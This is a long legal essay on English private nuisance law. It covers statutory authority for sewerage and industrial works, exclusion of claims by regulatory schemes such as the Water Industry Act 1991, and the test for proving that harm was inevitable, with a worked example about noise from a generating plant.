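A nuisance clause provides that the statute does not authorise, or does not excuse, a nuisance. Victorian sewerage Acts contained many of them, in several forms. The Towns Improvement Clauses Act 1847 let town commissioners empty their sewers into the sea or a public river, provided that the sewers "shall in no case become a nuisance". Under another section, nothing in the Act made lawful what would otherwise be a nuisance at common law. The Public Health Act 1848 required a local board to get written consent before it interfered with a watercourse in which certain owners had an interest. Section 17 of the 1875 Act withheld any authority to send sewage into a stream or canal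 until the sewage was free of foul matter.

Public bodies tried to get round these clauses. In Oldaker v Hunt (1854) a board of health wanted to discharge sewage into the Avon upstream of fields where the plaintiffs watered their cattle. It relied on the breadth of its powers, but they did not cover the discharge without the plaintiffs' consent. Birmingham's council argued in 1858 that people in a growing town must put up with some inconvenience. Vice-Chancellor Page Wood replied that the court had to take private rights exactly as Parliament had left them, and the nuisance clause had left the plaintiff's rights intact.

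In Attorney General v Leeds Corporation (1870), the corporation argued that it could not drain the town without creating a nuisance. A defendant relying on an ordinary statutory power that does not mention nuisance must prove just that. But Lord Hatherley, the Lord Chancellor, said that Parliament had required drainage without nuisance, so the court had to assume that this could be done. Letting the nuisance continue because it was unavoidable would contradict the Act.

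The reasoning makes more sense as a rule about who must solve the problem than as a factual assumption, which the engineers may know to be false. A town can treat its sewage, discharge it elsewhere, or obtain the rights of the people downstream. If all of these are too expensive, it can ask Parliament for a wider power. It cannot carry on and leave the harm to the riparian owners, the people who own land along the river. The courts also softened the result in practice by suspending the injunction against Leeds to give it time for works. In Price's, Cozens-Hardy accepted that public welfare may justify such a delay, but not a refusal of all relief.

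A nuisance clause therefore makes it unnecessary to ask whether the nuisance was inevitable. Inevitability matters only as a way of finding out whether the statute authorised the nuisance. As Lord Reed and Lord Hodge point out, a court need not consider it once it is clear for some other reason that the statute did not.

A clause of this kind applies only within its own terms, and drafters often attach it to some powers and not others. Section 117 of the Water Industry Act 1991 forbids nuisance in the exercise of certain listed functions, and provides that a second list of sections does not authorise putting untreated foul water into watercourses. Neither list includes the power to lay pipes in section 159. In British Waterways, this omission counted against the company. If section 159 had carried an implied power to discharge, nothing would have stopped the company from pouring foul water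 into the canal routinely and in unlimited quantities, and the Act's compensation provisions would not have covered the damage. The Court of Appeal treated both results as reasons for refusing to imply the power.

### Two implications that succeeded

Public bodies have sometimes persuaded courts to imply a right. In Durrant v Branksome Urban District Council (1897), the Court of Appeal considered whether a local authority could discharge clean or treated water into a private watercourse. Nothing in the Public Health Act 1875 expressly allowed this, but the court inferred the right from section 17, which withheld authority to discharge sewage or filthy water. The judges thought this restriction would have been pointless unless the Act allowed the discharge of water that was not filthy, an inference one of them called irresistible.

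A drafter might have included section 17 out of caution, or with public rivers in mind, without supposing that councils could already use private streams for nothing. Lord Sumption noted that the court in Durrant did not claim the right was necessary for the council to do its work. It could not have claimed this, because the 1875 Act gave councils wide powers of compulsory purchase. Durrant is an example of a right implicit in express words. That right was easier to accept because section 308 gave full compensation to anyone the discharges damaged, and because water that met the section 17 standard would do less harm than sewage.

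Councils and their successors relied on the right for nearly a century. The 1991 Act then rearranged the legislation that followed privatisation, and put the provisions behind Durrant into different words and a much more elaborate scheme. In the 2014 case, the canal owners argued that the right no longer existed. United Utilities, the sewerage company, replied with a broad argument and a narrow one.

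The Supreme Court rejected the broad argument that section 159 implied a right to discharge treated water from any outfall, old or new, and approved British Waterways. A company planning a new outfall can negotiate for the right to use it, or buy that right compulsorily, before laying the pipe.

The narrow argument concerned outfalls already in use on 1 December 1991, when the Act came into force. The company had a duty to keep its area drained, and householders had a right to connect to its sewers. Section 116 forbade the company to close a sewer until it had provided another that worked as well. Some of the existing sewers emptied into private canals, and the company could not have rebuilt them or acquired new rights immediately. If the old right had lapsed, every discharge from that date would have been a tort. The company could have stopped only by blocking the outfalls, which would have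 breached section 116 and made water back up into the streets. Sumption called this "legally incoherent" and held that the Act implicitly authorised the company to go on using the existing outfalls.

Lord Toulson reached the same result more briefly, reasoning that an Act that forbids a company to stop using a sewer must allow it to continue. Lord Neuberger agreed, but gave more weight to Durrant and to the general rule that repealing an Act does not remove rights already acquired under it. He also thought it unlikely that a consolidating Act, which is meant to tidy up existing law, had abolished a right on which the industry depended without expressly saying so.

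Sumption admitted that the solution went further than the problem, since the company may use the old outfalls indefinitely, while the difficulty would have lasted only until it could make other arrangements. He accepted this as the lesser anomaly because a court interpreting an Act cannot invent a timetable for replacing sewers. The Act still protects the canal owners by providing full compensation for damage from the exercise of powers under section 116.

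The implied right covered only treated effluent and surface water, for the same reason in both cases. In Durrant the court implied the right from a section whose purpose was to keep sewage out of streams, so the right could hardly include sewage. In 2014 the right was implied from section 116, and section 117(5) expressly prevents section 116 from authorising the discharge of untreated foul water into a watercourse. Section 186(3) also protects the quality of the water in a canal unless the people with rights in it consent. The company could not have shown that untreated discharges were unavoidable either, because investment in better infrastructure and treatment could prevent them, as it accepted in the later case.

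### When the indicators conflict

Most statutes contain indicators for and against the defence, and the cases show which prevail. Leeds had a duty to drain the town, and may well have been right that it could not do so cleanly, but its defence failed because of the nuisance clause. A nuisance clause defeats the defence for the powers it covers. Express permission to cause the harm would establish the defence. So would proof that the body could not use its power or perform its duty without causing the harm, provided that no clause forbids the nuisance.

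The other indicators only help a court decide what the power or duty was. The defence succeeded in Truman even though the company chose its own site, and in Brand even though the claimant received no compensation. The railways succeeded with mere powers, while the council in Llanrwst failed despite having a duty. Of these indicators, close identification of the project and its site deserves the most weight, because it narrows the alternatives a neighbour can point to. The absence of compensation comes next. The choice between "may" and "shall" matters least unless, as with section 116, the duty is so specific that obeying it means doing the thing complained of.

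## When a regulatory scheme shuts out a claim without authorising the harm

A statute can bar a neighbour from suing over a nuisance it does not authorise, usually because it makes a regulator responsible for dealing with the harm. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court treated this kind of immunity from suit as separate from statutory authority.

A defendant who relies on implied authority has to show that it could not have avoided the harm, but one who relies on exclusion can admit that it could have, and even that it broke the law. It argues only that enforcement is the regulator's job. The neighbour may then be worse off than if the statute had authorised the harm, because statutory compensation is normally payable only for authorised acts. The leading English cases on exclusion concern sewage.

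### The flooded garden

Peter Marcic lived in a family house in Stanmore, north-west London, according to the Estates Gazette report of the trial. From 1992, heavy rain repeatedly overloaded the surface water sewer and flooded his property. Some of the water also entered the foul sewer, and sewage came back up the drain from his house. The sewers had been big enough when they were laid, but the Law Gazette's *Marcic v Thames Water Utilities Ltd* notes that newer properties had since connected to the system as of right, so Thames Water could not refuse them.

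Marcic sued in nuisance for damages and for injunctions to stop the flooding and make Thames improve the system. *Legal update* reports that in 2003 Thames carried out works that solved the problem for his property and 250 others. By the time the House of Lords decided Marcic v Thames Water in December 2003, only damages were in dispute.

Marcic had to show that Thames was responsible for the flooding even though it had not created the problem. He relied on a rule from Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan (1940). In that case a local authority had trespassed on the defendants' land and laid a pipe in a ditch without a proper grating. Leaves blocked the pipe in a storm and the water flooded a neighbour's land. The defendants were liable, although they had not laid the pipe, because they knew or should have known of the danger and did nothing about it. Lawyers call this "continuing" a nuisance,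 and a claimant who relies on it must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable steps. The Court of Appeal applied the rule to Thames and found for Marcic.

Marcic said Thames should have built a bigger sewer, and the House of Lords held that he could not sue over its failure to do so. Victorian courts had decided that there is no common law duty to build public sewers. The work involves entering and buying other people's land, which requires statutory powers. In Robinson v Workington Corporation (1897), new houses had overloaded a sewer and sewage had backed up into older houses, much as in Stanmore. Lord Esher, the Master of the Rolls, said that if a duty exists only because of a statute, and the same statute provides a remedy for breach, no other remedy is available.

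Section 94(1) of the Water Industry Act 1991 required Thames to provide and extend its sewers. Section 18 leaves enforcement to the government and the regulator (now Ofwat), which can order a company to comply. A householder can sue for inadequate drainage only if the company disobeys such an order. The Lords unanimously rejected Marcic's nuisance and human rights claims, but did not hold that the Act authorised Thames to flood his property.

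Lord Hoffmann also reasoned more broadly that a court can decide what is reasonable between two ordinary landowners, but that a large utility's capital spending is different because someone has to decide whose flooding to deal with first. Parliament had given that decision to administrators. Lord Nicholls feared that a parallel right to sue would "set at nought the statutory scheme".

### From new sewers to bad smells

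On its own, the broader reason could protect a water company from almost any claim, since most improvements cost money and Ofwat has a say in how much the company can raise. Thames tried to extend it in *Hanifa Dobson et al v Thames Water Utilities Limited*, a group claim the High Court decided in 2007. People living near the Mogden sewage works in west London complained of smells and mosquitoes. Thames replied that they were really accusing it of breaching another duty under section 94, to deal effectually with the contents of its sewers, and that only Ofwat could enforce that duty.

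The residents answered that a company can get rid of all its sewage and still produce a smell. They said they wanted better environmental controls at the works, not more capacity. Thames accepted that its argument did not cover mosquitoes that bred in standing water and lush vegetation on the site and had nothing to do with the sewage.

Mr Justice Ramsey thought the residents might have a claim if they proved negligence and the court could decide the claim without conflicting with Ofwat's role. Whether it could might depend on whether the claim concerned policy or day-to-day operations, or capital or running costs. High Court judges followed this reasoning in at least three later cases about poor maintenance.

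The Supreme Court has since rejected both of Ramsey's conditions. Marcic did not make negligence a requirement of nuisance. Thames ran the Mogden works, which produced the smell, so it had caused the nuisance itself, just as an oil refinery's operator causes the refinery's smell. The residents did not need to rely on the rule about continuing a nuisance, so they did not have to prove that Thames should have built anything.

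### The Manchester Ship Canal

United Utilities has about 100 outfalls into the Manchester Ship Canal. They normally discharge surface water and treated effluent, but the system is designed so that some of them discharge foul water when sewage and rainwater exceed its capacity or equipment fails. The canal's owner wanted United Utilities to pay for a licence to pollute the canal and threatened to sue in nuisance and trespass. United Utilities asked the court to declare that the owner could not bring such a claim.

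The case isolates the question of exclusion because United Utilities conceded the other issues. It accepted that the Act did not authorise the foul discharges and that investment could prevent them. It argued that the discharges breached its section 94 duty to drain the area properly, and that only the regulator could act on that breach.

Mr Justice Fancourt agreed in 2021. He thought the facts were materially the same as in Marcic, because United Utilities could do nothing about the discharges except improve its system. He declared that the canal company could not sue without alleging negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

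The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2022. Lord Justice Nugee pointed out that Mr Marcic had sued over sewage in his garden, and took the Lords' remarks about building sewers to mean only that new sewers were the practical way to stop it. On that reading, the decision in Marcic excluded any claim over a nuisance whose underlying cause was inadequate infrastructure. Nugee admitted that this reading was in tension with the Act's wording and left it unclear what the Act's protections for watercourses achieved in practice. The result would have applied to every privately owned river, lake and canal, however often a company polluted it.

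The Supreme Court heard the appeal in March 2023 with an enlarged panel of seven justices because it thought it might have to depart from Marcic. In July 2024 it unanimously allowed the canal company's appeal and found that it did not need to depart from Marcic.

### Why the claim survived

Lord Reed and Lord Hodge began with the canal company's property right in clean water, which the common law protects. Under the principle of legality, a statute could remove that protection only by express words or necessary implication. They found neither, and saw signs in several provisions that the protection remained.

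The limits in sections 117(5) and 186(3), on discharging untreated sewage and on damaging the water without consent, would have no purpose if nobody could sue a company that exceeded them. United Utilities suggested that they might still apply to operational failures, though not to failures to invest, but the court saw nothing in the Act that confined them in this way. Another provision lets an owner refer a dispute over damage to the water to arbitration. It gives no remedy to an owner who wins, so it makes sense only if the owner can then sue. The owner may also choose not to arbitrate, so there must be some alternative.

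The argument about compensation is the most persuasive, and the easiest to apply to other statutes. If a company lawfully discharges treated water through an old outfall and damages the canal, the owner is entitled to compensation under the Act. If it discharges raw sewage, it is acting outside its powers and the compensation scheme does not apply. On United Utilities' argument the owner could not sue either, and would get nothing because the company had acted unlawfully. Ofwat could step in, but its orders deal with the future and would not make up for past damage. Lord Reed and Lord Hodge agreed with the canal company's counsel that this result would be perverse.

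They also thought it unlikely, as Lord Neuberger had in 2014, that a consolidating Act had abolished an existing right without express words. The right here was a claim that landowners had been winning since the 1850s.

The court decided the point under section 18(8), which restricts the remedies for breach of a requirement that Ofwat can enforce, but keeps any that are available for the same conduct "otherwise than by virtue of its constituting" a breach. It held that the subsection excludes a claim only if the breach is an "essential ingredient" of it, meaning something the claimant must prove to win. A claim is not excluded merely because the breach was an underlying cause of the harm.

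The court illustrated the difference with Pride of Derby v British Celanese (1953). An angling club sued Derby Corporation for polluting the river Derwent with effluent from its sewage works. The works had become too small for the town, and the corporation argued that it could solve the problem only by enlarging them. The club won because it was complaining about what the corporation put into the river, and it did not have to prove that Derby needed bigger works. The Lords had cited this case with approval in Marcic, which is hard to reconcile with the lower courts' later reading of that decision.

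Marcic had to prove that Thames should have built a new sewer, because he had no other way to hold it responsible for the flood. United Utilities was responsible for the canal discharges without that proof, because its system was working as its engineers had designed it to.

This distinction is sound as a matter of causation, and it is older than Marcic. In Smeaton v Ilford Corporation (1954), a claim also failed after an overloaded sewer blew off a manhole cover and flooded a garden. But the distinction gives odd results. A company that builds an outfall for overflow can be liable for the sewage that comes out, while a company whose sewers overflow by accident into someone's garden may not be, though both may need to pay for the same kind of works. The 2024 decision helped householders in Marcic's position only by confirming that they can still sue if the flooding results from a failure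 to clean or maintain the sewer.

### Damages without an injunction

An article in Local Government Lawyer criticised the decision for eroding a scheme under which Ofwat balances the interests of customers a company harms against those of all its other customers. The objection is strongest against injunctions. Sewerage companies agree five-year spending programmes with Ofwat and the Environment Agency, and those programmes affect customers' bills. A United Utilities director gave evidence that money for an extra project could come only from higher bills or from other projects. If a judge ordered a company to rebuild part of its network for one landowner, work to prevent flooding elsewhere might be delayed.

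The Supreme Court accepted that an injunction of this kind might disrupt the scheme, and that a court may refuse one for that reason. In the earlier sewage cases, judges had usually suspended the injunction instead of refusing it. In Pride of Derby, Lord Justice Denning said that only an overriding public interest would justify putting off the works. The Supreme Court left more room to refuse an injunction altogether, but it did not accept that the risk of disruption was also a reason to refuse damages.

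A landowner can recover common law damages for harm already suffered. Section 50 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 also allows a court to award damages for future harm instead of an injunction, so the owner does not have to bring a new claim after every storm. The company can then keep to the programme it agreed with Ofwat and pay the owner until it builds better infrastructure. The court said this only prevents the company from leaving the costs of its operations with the people it harms.

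Damages may be small. CMS's *Could Supreme Court sewage decision open the floodgates?* (2024), by a law firm that defends nuisance claims, notes that there are few reported awards. It suggests that judges may take account of companies' investment needs and the effect on bills. It also predicts that claimants will have trouble proving that outfalls which operate only occasionally caused the poor quality of a large, fast-moving body of water. The Supreme Court decided that the canal company could sue, but did not decide whether its claim would succeed.

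Flexibility about remedies would not have helped Marcic. By the time he reached the House of Lords he was asking only for damages, and he lost because he had no claim in tort for which a court could award them.

### Using the test

A litigant can apply the test by listing what the claimant must prove and deleting every reference to the regulatory Act. If a complete tort remains, the claim survives, even if the same conduct also breaches the Act or could be put right only by expensive works. If the claim is incomplete without a duty created by the Act, and the Act provides its own way of enforcing that duty, the claimant has to go to the regulator.

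Section 94 imposes a duty to clean sewers, which Ofwat can enforce, but failing to clean them can also be a tort. In Baron v Portslade Urban District Council (1900) the council argued that a complaint to the government was the only remedy for a sewer it had failed to clean. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the common law already required the council to manage its existing sewers with proper care.

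Drafters should not assume that a regulator's power to issue orders and fines removes neighbours' claims. Section 18(8) is a good model if only the regulator is meant to enforce the statutory duties and ordinary tort claims are to remain available. A drafter who also wants to exclude nuisance claims should say so expressly, and should check whether people harmed by unlawful acts would then have less redress than people harmed by lawful ones. Where a statute has no exclusion clause, the defendant must show that the claim is inconsistent with the scheme. In the canal case, the only possible inconsistency concerned injunctions, so it affected the remedy but did not bar the claim.

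### A claim about water bills

The test has since come up in a competition claim. Professor Carolyn Roberts wants to sue six water companies for abuse of a dominant position under the Competition Act 1998, seeking up to £1.5 billion on behalf of millions of household customers. She alleges that the companies under-reported pollution incidents to Ofwat, which then allowed them to charge higher prices than it should have. The companies relied on section 18(8) because accurate reporting was also a condition of their licences, which Ofwat enforces under section 18.

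The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused to let the claim go ahead in March 2025, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision by two to one in *Roberts v Severn Trent Water* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos and Lady Justice Falk reasoned that the reports could mislead Ofwat only because it assumed that the companies were obeying their duty to report accurately. Without that duty, it would not have mattered whether the companies reported all, some or none of the incidents, so the judges concluded that the breach was essential to the claim. They said that the subsection had to be read "purposively and realistically", and that Roberts could not separate her complaint from the scheme that set the prices.

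Lord Justice Zacaroli dissented. As the Solicitors Journal's *Roberts v Severn Trent Water* explains, he thought Roberts had to prove that the companies gave Ofwat inaccurate information, that this led Ofwat to set their revenue too high, and that customers paid more, none of which required proof that anyone had broken a licence condition. He pointed to the drug company AstraZeneca, which had abused its dominant position by misleading patent offices even though it had no duty to report to them.

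The dissent is closer to the 2024 test. The majority answered the objection that the claim depended on the existence of the reporting duty, not its breach, by saying that realistically these were "different sides of the same coin". But the Supreme Court had relied on much the same distinction when it separated the ingredients of a claim from its background. The majority's better point is that the overcharging could not have happened without Ofwat's price controls, whereas sewage can pollute a canal with or without a regulator. Hara, in *Court of Appeal curtails competition claims in water overcharging dispute*, objects that under the ruling a scheme meant to protect customers from monopoly prices protects the companies accused of gaming it.

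A "realistic" approach might bring back the broad reading of Marcic, since a water company could say that any complaint about sewage is realistically a complaint about investment. The majority gave landowners some protection against this by sharply contrasting Roberts's claim with the canal company's, which rested on a long-established property right and made sense without any mention of the regulatory scheme. The Supreme Court gave Roberts permission to appeal on 29 June 2026 and, according to Travers Smith's *Could the floodgates be opened?*, is due to hear the case in February 2027.

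## Proving that the harm was inevitable

Even an Act that clearly authorises an activity protects the operator only against claims for harm that the operator could not have avoided. The operator has to prove that the harm was unavoidable, mostly with evidence about engineering and cost. The rules come mainly from two disputes, one in the 1920s over a power station near Manchester and one fifty years later over an oil refinery in Wales.

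### The power station at Barton

Manchester Corporation ran a power station at Barton under a local Act of 1914, and fumes from its chimneys damaged the fields of Farnworth, a nearby farmer. In *Manchester Corporation v Farnworth*, Viscount Dunedin laid down the test that courts still use. If Parliament has authorised something in a certain place, nobody can sue over a nuisance that inevitably results from it. The defendant must prove that the nuisance was inevitable. The standard is "what is possible according to the state of scientific knowledge at the time", combined with a common-sense view of what is practicable, given the situation and the expense.

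The burden of proof follows from the presumption that private rights survive. It also makes practical sense, because the council's engineers knew what equipment they had considered and what it would have cost, while a farmer could hardly find out.

Viscount Sumner accepted that the case would have been simple if the Act had directed the council to use the plant it originally built, but he found that the Act's general words did not specify any particular plant or way of running it. The council therefore had to show that it had used all due and reasonable means to avoid a nuisance. It failed, and the House of Lords upheld an injunction but suspended it to give the council time to look for a remedy.

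Other people living near power stations noticed the decision. In December 1929, an MP asked the Minister of Transport to make sure that a station planned for London would not cause a similar nuisance (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 December 1929 vol 233 cc1398-9*, 1929). A year later, Fulham's council wanted to enlarge its own station. The City of Westminster's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Westminster, City of* (1930) records that several local authorities, "fortified by the decision", decided to object and to appear at any public inquiry. An operator has good reason to deal with such objections before it builds, because it might later have to prove that it could not have built a cleaner plant.

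### Science, situation and expense

Dunedin did not say which "time" he meant. Suppose an operator builds the quietest plant available, and five years later someone invents a better silencer. A continuing nuisance gives the neighbour a new claim each day, as the UK Supreme Court noted in the canal case. This suggests that a judge should ask what was feasible on the days each claim covers. That would not make every old plant unlawful, because the judge would also consider expense, which includes the cost of altering a working plant.

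Dunedin used "situation" to mean the conditions at the site. His test applies where Parliament has authorised the work "in a certain place", so a neighbour cannot argue, as the smallpox hospital's neighbours could, that the operator should have built it elsewhere.

Judges have disagreed more about whether the expense of avoiding the nuisance matters. According to the summary in *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining Ltd*, the refinery case, Lord Edmund-Davies said that a defendant who relies on an implied power must show that the nuisance was wholly unavoidable, whatever the expense. On that view, the defence would fail if the defendant could have avoided the nuisance, even by doubling the price of the project. Dunedin's test takes cost into account. It is the safer guide to English law because the UK Supreme Court adopted it in 2024.

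It is also the better rule, because a promoter with unlimited money could put almost any railway in a tunnel, and the stricter version would therefore leave very little of the defence. Parliament sometimes considers such alternatives itself. Wilde reports that Hillingdon's council asked for the HS2 line to cross the Colne Valley in a tunnel instead of on a viaduct, and that the Commons committee on the Bill firmly refused. After that refusal, a judge could hardly find that the company should have built the tunnel.

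A neighbour could use evidence of a cheap precaution to answer a claim in court that noise was inevitable. Objectors to a railway scheme between Bicester and Oxford gave this kind of evidence at a public inquiry. They wanted a barrier to stop passing trains from frightening horses at a riding school. They argued that its cost of £50,000 to £100,000 was modest compared with the risk of a serious accident in a riding lesson, since the promoter's own costings allowed £1.6 million for each life saved.

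Dunedin said that practical feasibility could not be rigidly defined, and nobody has expressed the test as a percentage of a project's cost. The test may still be stricter than a requirement of reasonableness. The HS2 Act has a separate defence to statutory nuisance proceedings over noise, which applies if the harm could not reasonably have been avoided. Wilde suggests that this defence is arguably easier for the company to satisfy.

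### The refinery at Milford Haven

In the 1960s Gulf Oil wanted to build a refinery beside the deep harbour at Milford Haven, where large tankers could unload. It promoted a private Act, the Gulf Oil Refining Act 1965, which let it buy land compulsorily to build a refinery at Waterston, a small village nearby. The Act described the jetties and railway lines for the refinery in some detail, but it included almost nothing about the refinery itself and did not expressly authorise the company to operate it. Wilde notes that the Act was largely confined to matters such as acquiring land. Parliament left the refinery's design and layout to the ordinary planning system, and environmental protection was not a major consideration in the planning decisions that followed.

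After the refinery opened, villagers complained of smells, noise and vibration, and one of them, Mrs Allen, sued in nuisance. Before any trial of the facts, the courts had to decide whether the 1965 Act could give Gulf a defence.

The Court of Appeal said no. Lord Denning thought a power to acquire land and build works did not include a right to harm the neighbours by running a refinery. He also proposed a new approach to modern statutes. Since Parliament does not let private companies take land without paying for it, he thought courts should not assume it meant to let them damage land for profit without paying. Like Bramwell, he wanted companies to treat such payments as a business expense.

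The House of Lords reversed that decision by four to one. From the power to acquire land to build a refinery, the majority inferred authority to build one, and from that they inferred authority to refine oil. The second inference is hard to dispute because, as Lord Diplock pointed out, Parliament can hardly have wanted a refinery that would not be used. Lord Wilberforce said that authority to build and use an undertaking, whether express or by necessary implication, carries immunity from claims in nuisance. The lack of any compensation for people disturbed by the refinery did not change the majority's conclusion.

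Lord Keith dissented, refusing to infer immunity from what was essentially a power to buy land. Once Gulf had bought the site, he saw no reason to treat the company differently from any other landowner who builds a refinery and is liable to the neighbours for any nuisance it causes.

His reading fits the principle of legality better than the majority's. Gulf had promoted the Act and could have asked for an express power to operate the refinery, which would have made clear to the villagers what they stood to lose. In British Waterways, the Court of Appeal rejected an inference that was not obviously bolder than the one drawn in Allen. The best distinction between the cases is that Severn Trent's pipes could empty somewhere else, while the refinery at Waterston could only operate there. But Allen remains good law, so a lawyer has to work with the majority's view.

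The extract from Wilberforce's speech in *Allen v Gulf Oil Refinery* shows that the facts were still open, although the summary above it states that the company was not liable. Mrs Allen had to prove the smell, noise and vibration. Gulf then had "to show, if they can" that nobody could have built and run a refinery there without causing them.

### Any refinery, not this refinery

Wilberforce insisted that the comparison was with "any refinery" on the site, not the one Gulf had built. The judge has to imagine a refinery sited, built and run with as much regard as possible for the neighbours, and ask what nuisance would remain.

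Comparing the actual refinery with itself would make the defence circular. Every operator would succeed, because a given set of pumps and chimneys, run in a given way, will inevitably produce the noise and smell that it does. The comparison would also misdescribe what Parliament had agreed to, because the 1965 Act authorised a refinery at Waterston without settling its design. Nobody can say Parliament accepted the noise of pumps that Gulf chose later. Sumner had made the same point about the plant at Barton.

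The neighbour cannot make the hypothetical refinery as small as she likes. Wilberforce said that it had to conform with Parliament's intention, and he inferred its scale from the Act, which provided for jetties for large tankers, a certain area of land and railway lines to take the products away. A much smaller refinery might disturb nobody, but it would not be the one Parliament intended. Where an Act does not indicate scale, the parties will probably argue about scale as much as about silencers.

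Under Wilberforce's rule, the immunity covers only the nuisance that the imaginary refinery would have caused. If the real one is worse, the neighbour has a remedy for the difference. This is more precise than a rule under which the defence succeeds or fails as a whole. If Gulf had bought a noisy pump, it would have been liable for the extra noise but kept the rest of its protection. The same reasoning should apply to each kind of interference separately, since an operator may be unable to avoid noise but able to prevent smells.

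Wilberforce also reasoned that Parliament must have known a refinery would turn peaceful countryside into an industrial area, so the villagers could no longer expect the quiet they had enjoyed before. The Court of Appeal had also discussed this change in the character of the neighbourhood, but Wilberforce thought the immunity went further and covered noise that would be a nuisance even in an industrial district, provided that it was inevitable.

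### Geddis and the word "negligence"

Judges used to express the same idea by saying that a defendant must exercise its powers "without negligence". The phrase comes from Geddis v Proprietors of Bann Reservoir (1878), an appeal from Ireland, and has misled courts ever since.

An Act of 1836 authorised the company to build a reservoir at Lough Island Reavy, in County Down, and to keep the mills on the River Bann supplied with water throughout the year. The water reached the Bann through a smaller river, the Muddock. The Muddock's channel silted up near Geddis's farm and could no longer carry the extra water, which flooded his land. According to vLex's report of an earlier stage of the case, *Geddis v Proprietors of Bann Reservoir*, the company replied that this part of the channel was an ancient riverbed which it did not own. It had cleaned the artificial section, a long way upstream.

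In the Irish courts, the company won at trial in 1873, lost the verdict in 1874 and won again on appeal in 1876, when a majority held that it had built the works without negligence and had no duty to clean the river. The House of Lords found for Geddis because the company had power under its Act to clean the channel, and cleaning it would have prevented the flood.

People usually quote Lord Blackburn in *Geddis v Proprietors of Bann Reservoir* for the rule that nobody can sue over an authorised act done "without negligence", even if it causes damage. He gave "negligence" an unusual meaning. If the company could have prevented the damage by making reasonable use of its powers, statutory or common law, its failure to do so was negligence under this rule. A company that built its reservoir carefully and maintained everything it owned could therefore still be negligent if it failed to use those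 powers.

In Allen, Lord Wilberforce explained that "negligence" had a special sense here. To have immunity, an operator had to carry out the work with all reasonable regard and care for the interests of other people. In the ordinary tort of negligence, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it. Under the rule in Geddis, the claimant has to prove a nuisance, and the operator then has to prove that it could not reasonably have prevented the nuisance.

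The High Court missed this difference in the Mogden case, and its approach would have moved the burden from the company to its neighbours. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court said that the term "is best avoided" in this context because it had "unsurprisingly caused confusion". The court said that the test was inevitability, and pointed out that Dunedin had meant his formula to summarise the earlier cases, including Geddis.

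The advice is sensible, although "inevitable" sounds stricter than "all reasonable care", and Sumner and Wilberforce used the language of care in the cases that established the test. But an inevitability test that allows for expense and common sense is already largely a test of reasonableness, so the change of wording mainly clarifies who has to prove what. The term "negligence" is still needed in claims about accidental bursts, which have their own rules.

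### Defendants who could not prove it

In the 1960s the Greater London Council built ferry terminals on the Thames near Tate & Lyle's sugar refinery. The company had dredged a channel so that larger ships could reach its new jetty, but the design of the terminals made silt collect in the channel. *Tate & Lyle v Greater London Council* gives the cost of the extra dredging as £540,000. The claims in negligence and private nuisance failed because the company had no private right to any particular depth of water. The company succeeded in public nuisance because the silt also interfered with the public's right to navigate the river.

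The council relied on statutory authority, but *Tate and Lyle Industries Ltd v Greater London Council* records that the council had to show that it had taken all reasonable care in designing the terminals, and that it had not done so. Operating the ferries carefully could not make up for a bad design. The result also shows that "negligence" in the special sense has little to do with the tort of negligence. Tate & Lyle lost its claim in negligence, but the council's failure to show care in the design defeated its defence to another claim.

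A plant's past performance can also be evidence. Derby's sewage works did not pollute the river when they were new, and Lord Justice Romer held in the angling club's case that the works Parliament had authorised would not inevitably have caused a nuisance. If a plant has run cleanly for years, its owner will have difficulty proving that such a plant inevitably causes a nuisance.

In *Hunt Leather Pty Ltd v Transport for NSW* (2025), a public authority had arranged for a private consortium to build a light railway through the streets of Sydney. The authority planned the work in stages to limit the inconvenience and announced the dates in advance. Each stage took far longer than planned, partly because the planning had not allowed enough for pipes and cables under the roads. The trial judge was not satisfied that the authority had taken reasonable care to protect businesses along the route,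 or that the interference was inevitable. He awarded damages for part of the construction period, and the High Court of Australia restored his judgment. Some disruption is unavoidable when a city puts tracks in its streets, but that does not prove that its full duration is unavoidable if a better survey might have shortened the work.

### A worked example

Suppose an Act authorises a company to build and run a generating plant on a named site. The Act has no nuisance clause and does not mention compensation. The plant costs £400 million and produces 58 decibels of noise at the nearest house. The best feasible plant of the same capacity would produce 50. The company could reduce the noise to that level with a £3 million silencer.

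The owner of the house has to prove that the noise comes from the plant and is serious enough to be a nuisance. She does not have to prove that the company was careless, or understand how silencers work. The company then has to prove that the Act authorises the plant and that any feasible plant of that size, on that site, would produce 50 decibels at her house. If it proves both, it is immune for noise up to 50 decibels. It cannot show that the other eight decibels were inevitable, because the silencer would add less than one per cent to the cost of the plant.

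Her damages depend on how much the extra noise reduces the value of the house. A judge could not simply award her eight fifty-eighths of her loss, because decibels are not a proportional scale, and an increase of eight means roughly six times as much sound energy. Suppose the house would rent for £20,000 a year with no plant, £18,000 with the best feasible plant and £15,000 with the real one. She has lost £5,000 a year but can recover only the £3,000 caused by the extra noise. She could also ask for an injunction limiting the noise to 50 decibels, which in practice would make the company buy the silencer.

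Statutory authority matters only where the best feasible plant would still be a nuisance. If people in that district had to put up with 50 decibels anyway, that noise would not be a nuisance, and the company would not need the Act as a defence.

Now suppose that the silencer costs £300 million, three-quarters of the price of the plant. A judge applying Dunedin's test would probably find it infeasible. The best feasible plant then produces 58 decibels, the company is immune for all of that noise, and the owner has no claim in tort for the £5,000 a year. On Edmund-Davies's test she would keep her claim for the excess, because the company could have prevented it by paying for the silencer.

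The answer can change again with the evidence:

| What the evidence shows | Noise covered by immunity | What the owner can sue for |
|---|---|---|
| A £3 million silencer would bring the noise down to 50 | Up to 50 | The excess from 50 to 58 |
| The company offers no evidence about other plants | None | The whole nuisance at 58 |
| Only a £300 million silencer would help | Probably all 58 | Probably nothing |
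| The £300 million silencer is too expensive, but a £5 million wall would bring the noise down to 54 | Up to 54 | The excess from 54 to 58 |
| A silencer would cost £300 million now, but a different layout would have cost £2 million at the start and kept the noise to 50 | Up to 50 | The excess from 50 to 58 |

The company in the second row may well have built as quiet a plant as anyone could, but it loses because it did not prove that. The result in the last row follows from Wilberforce's instruction to imagine a plant that is carefully sited and built as well as carefully operated, and from the attention to design in the ferry case. Otherwise a company could save £2 million on the layout and then rely on the high cost of correcting its own mistake.

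### Should the neighbours pay?

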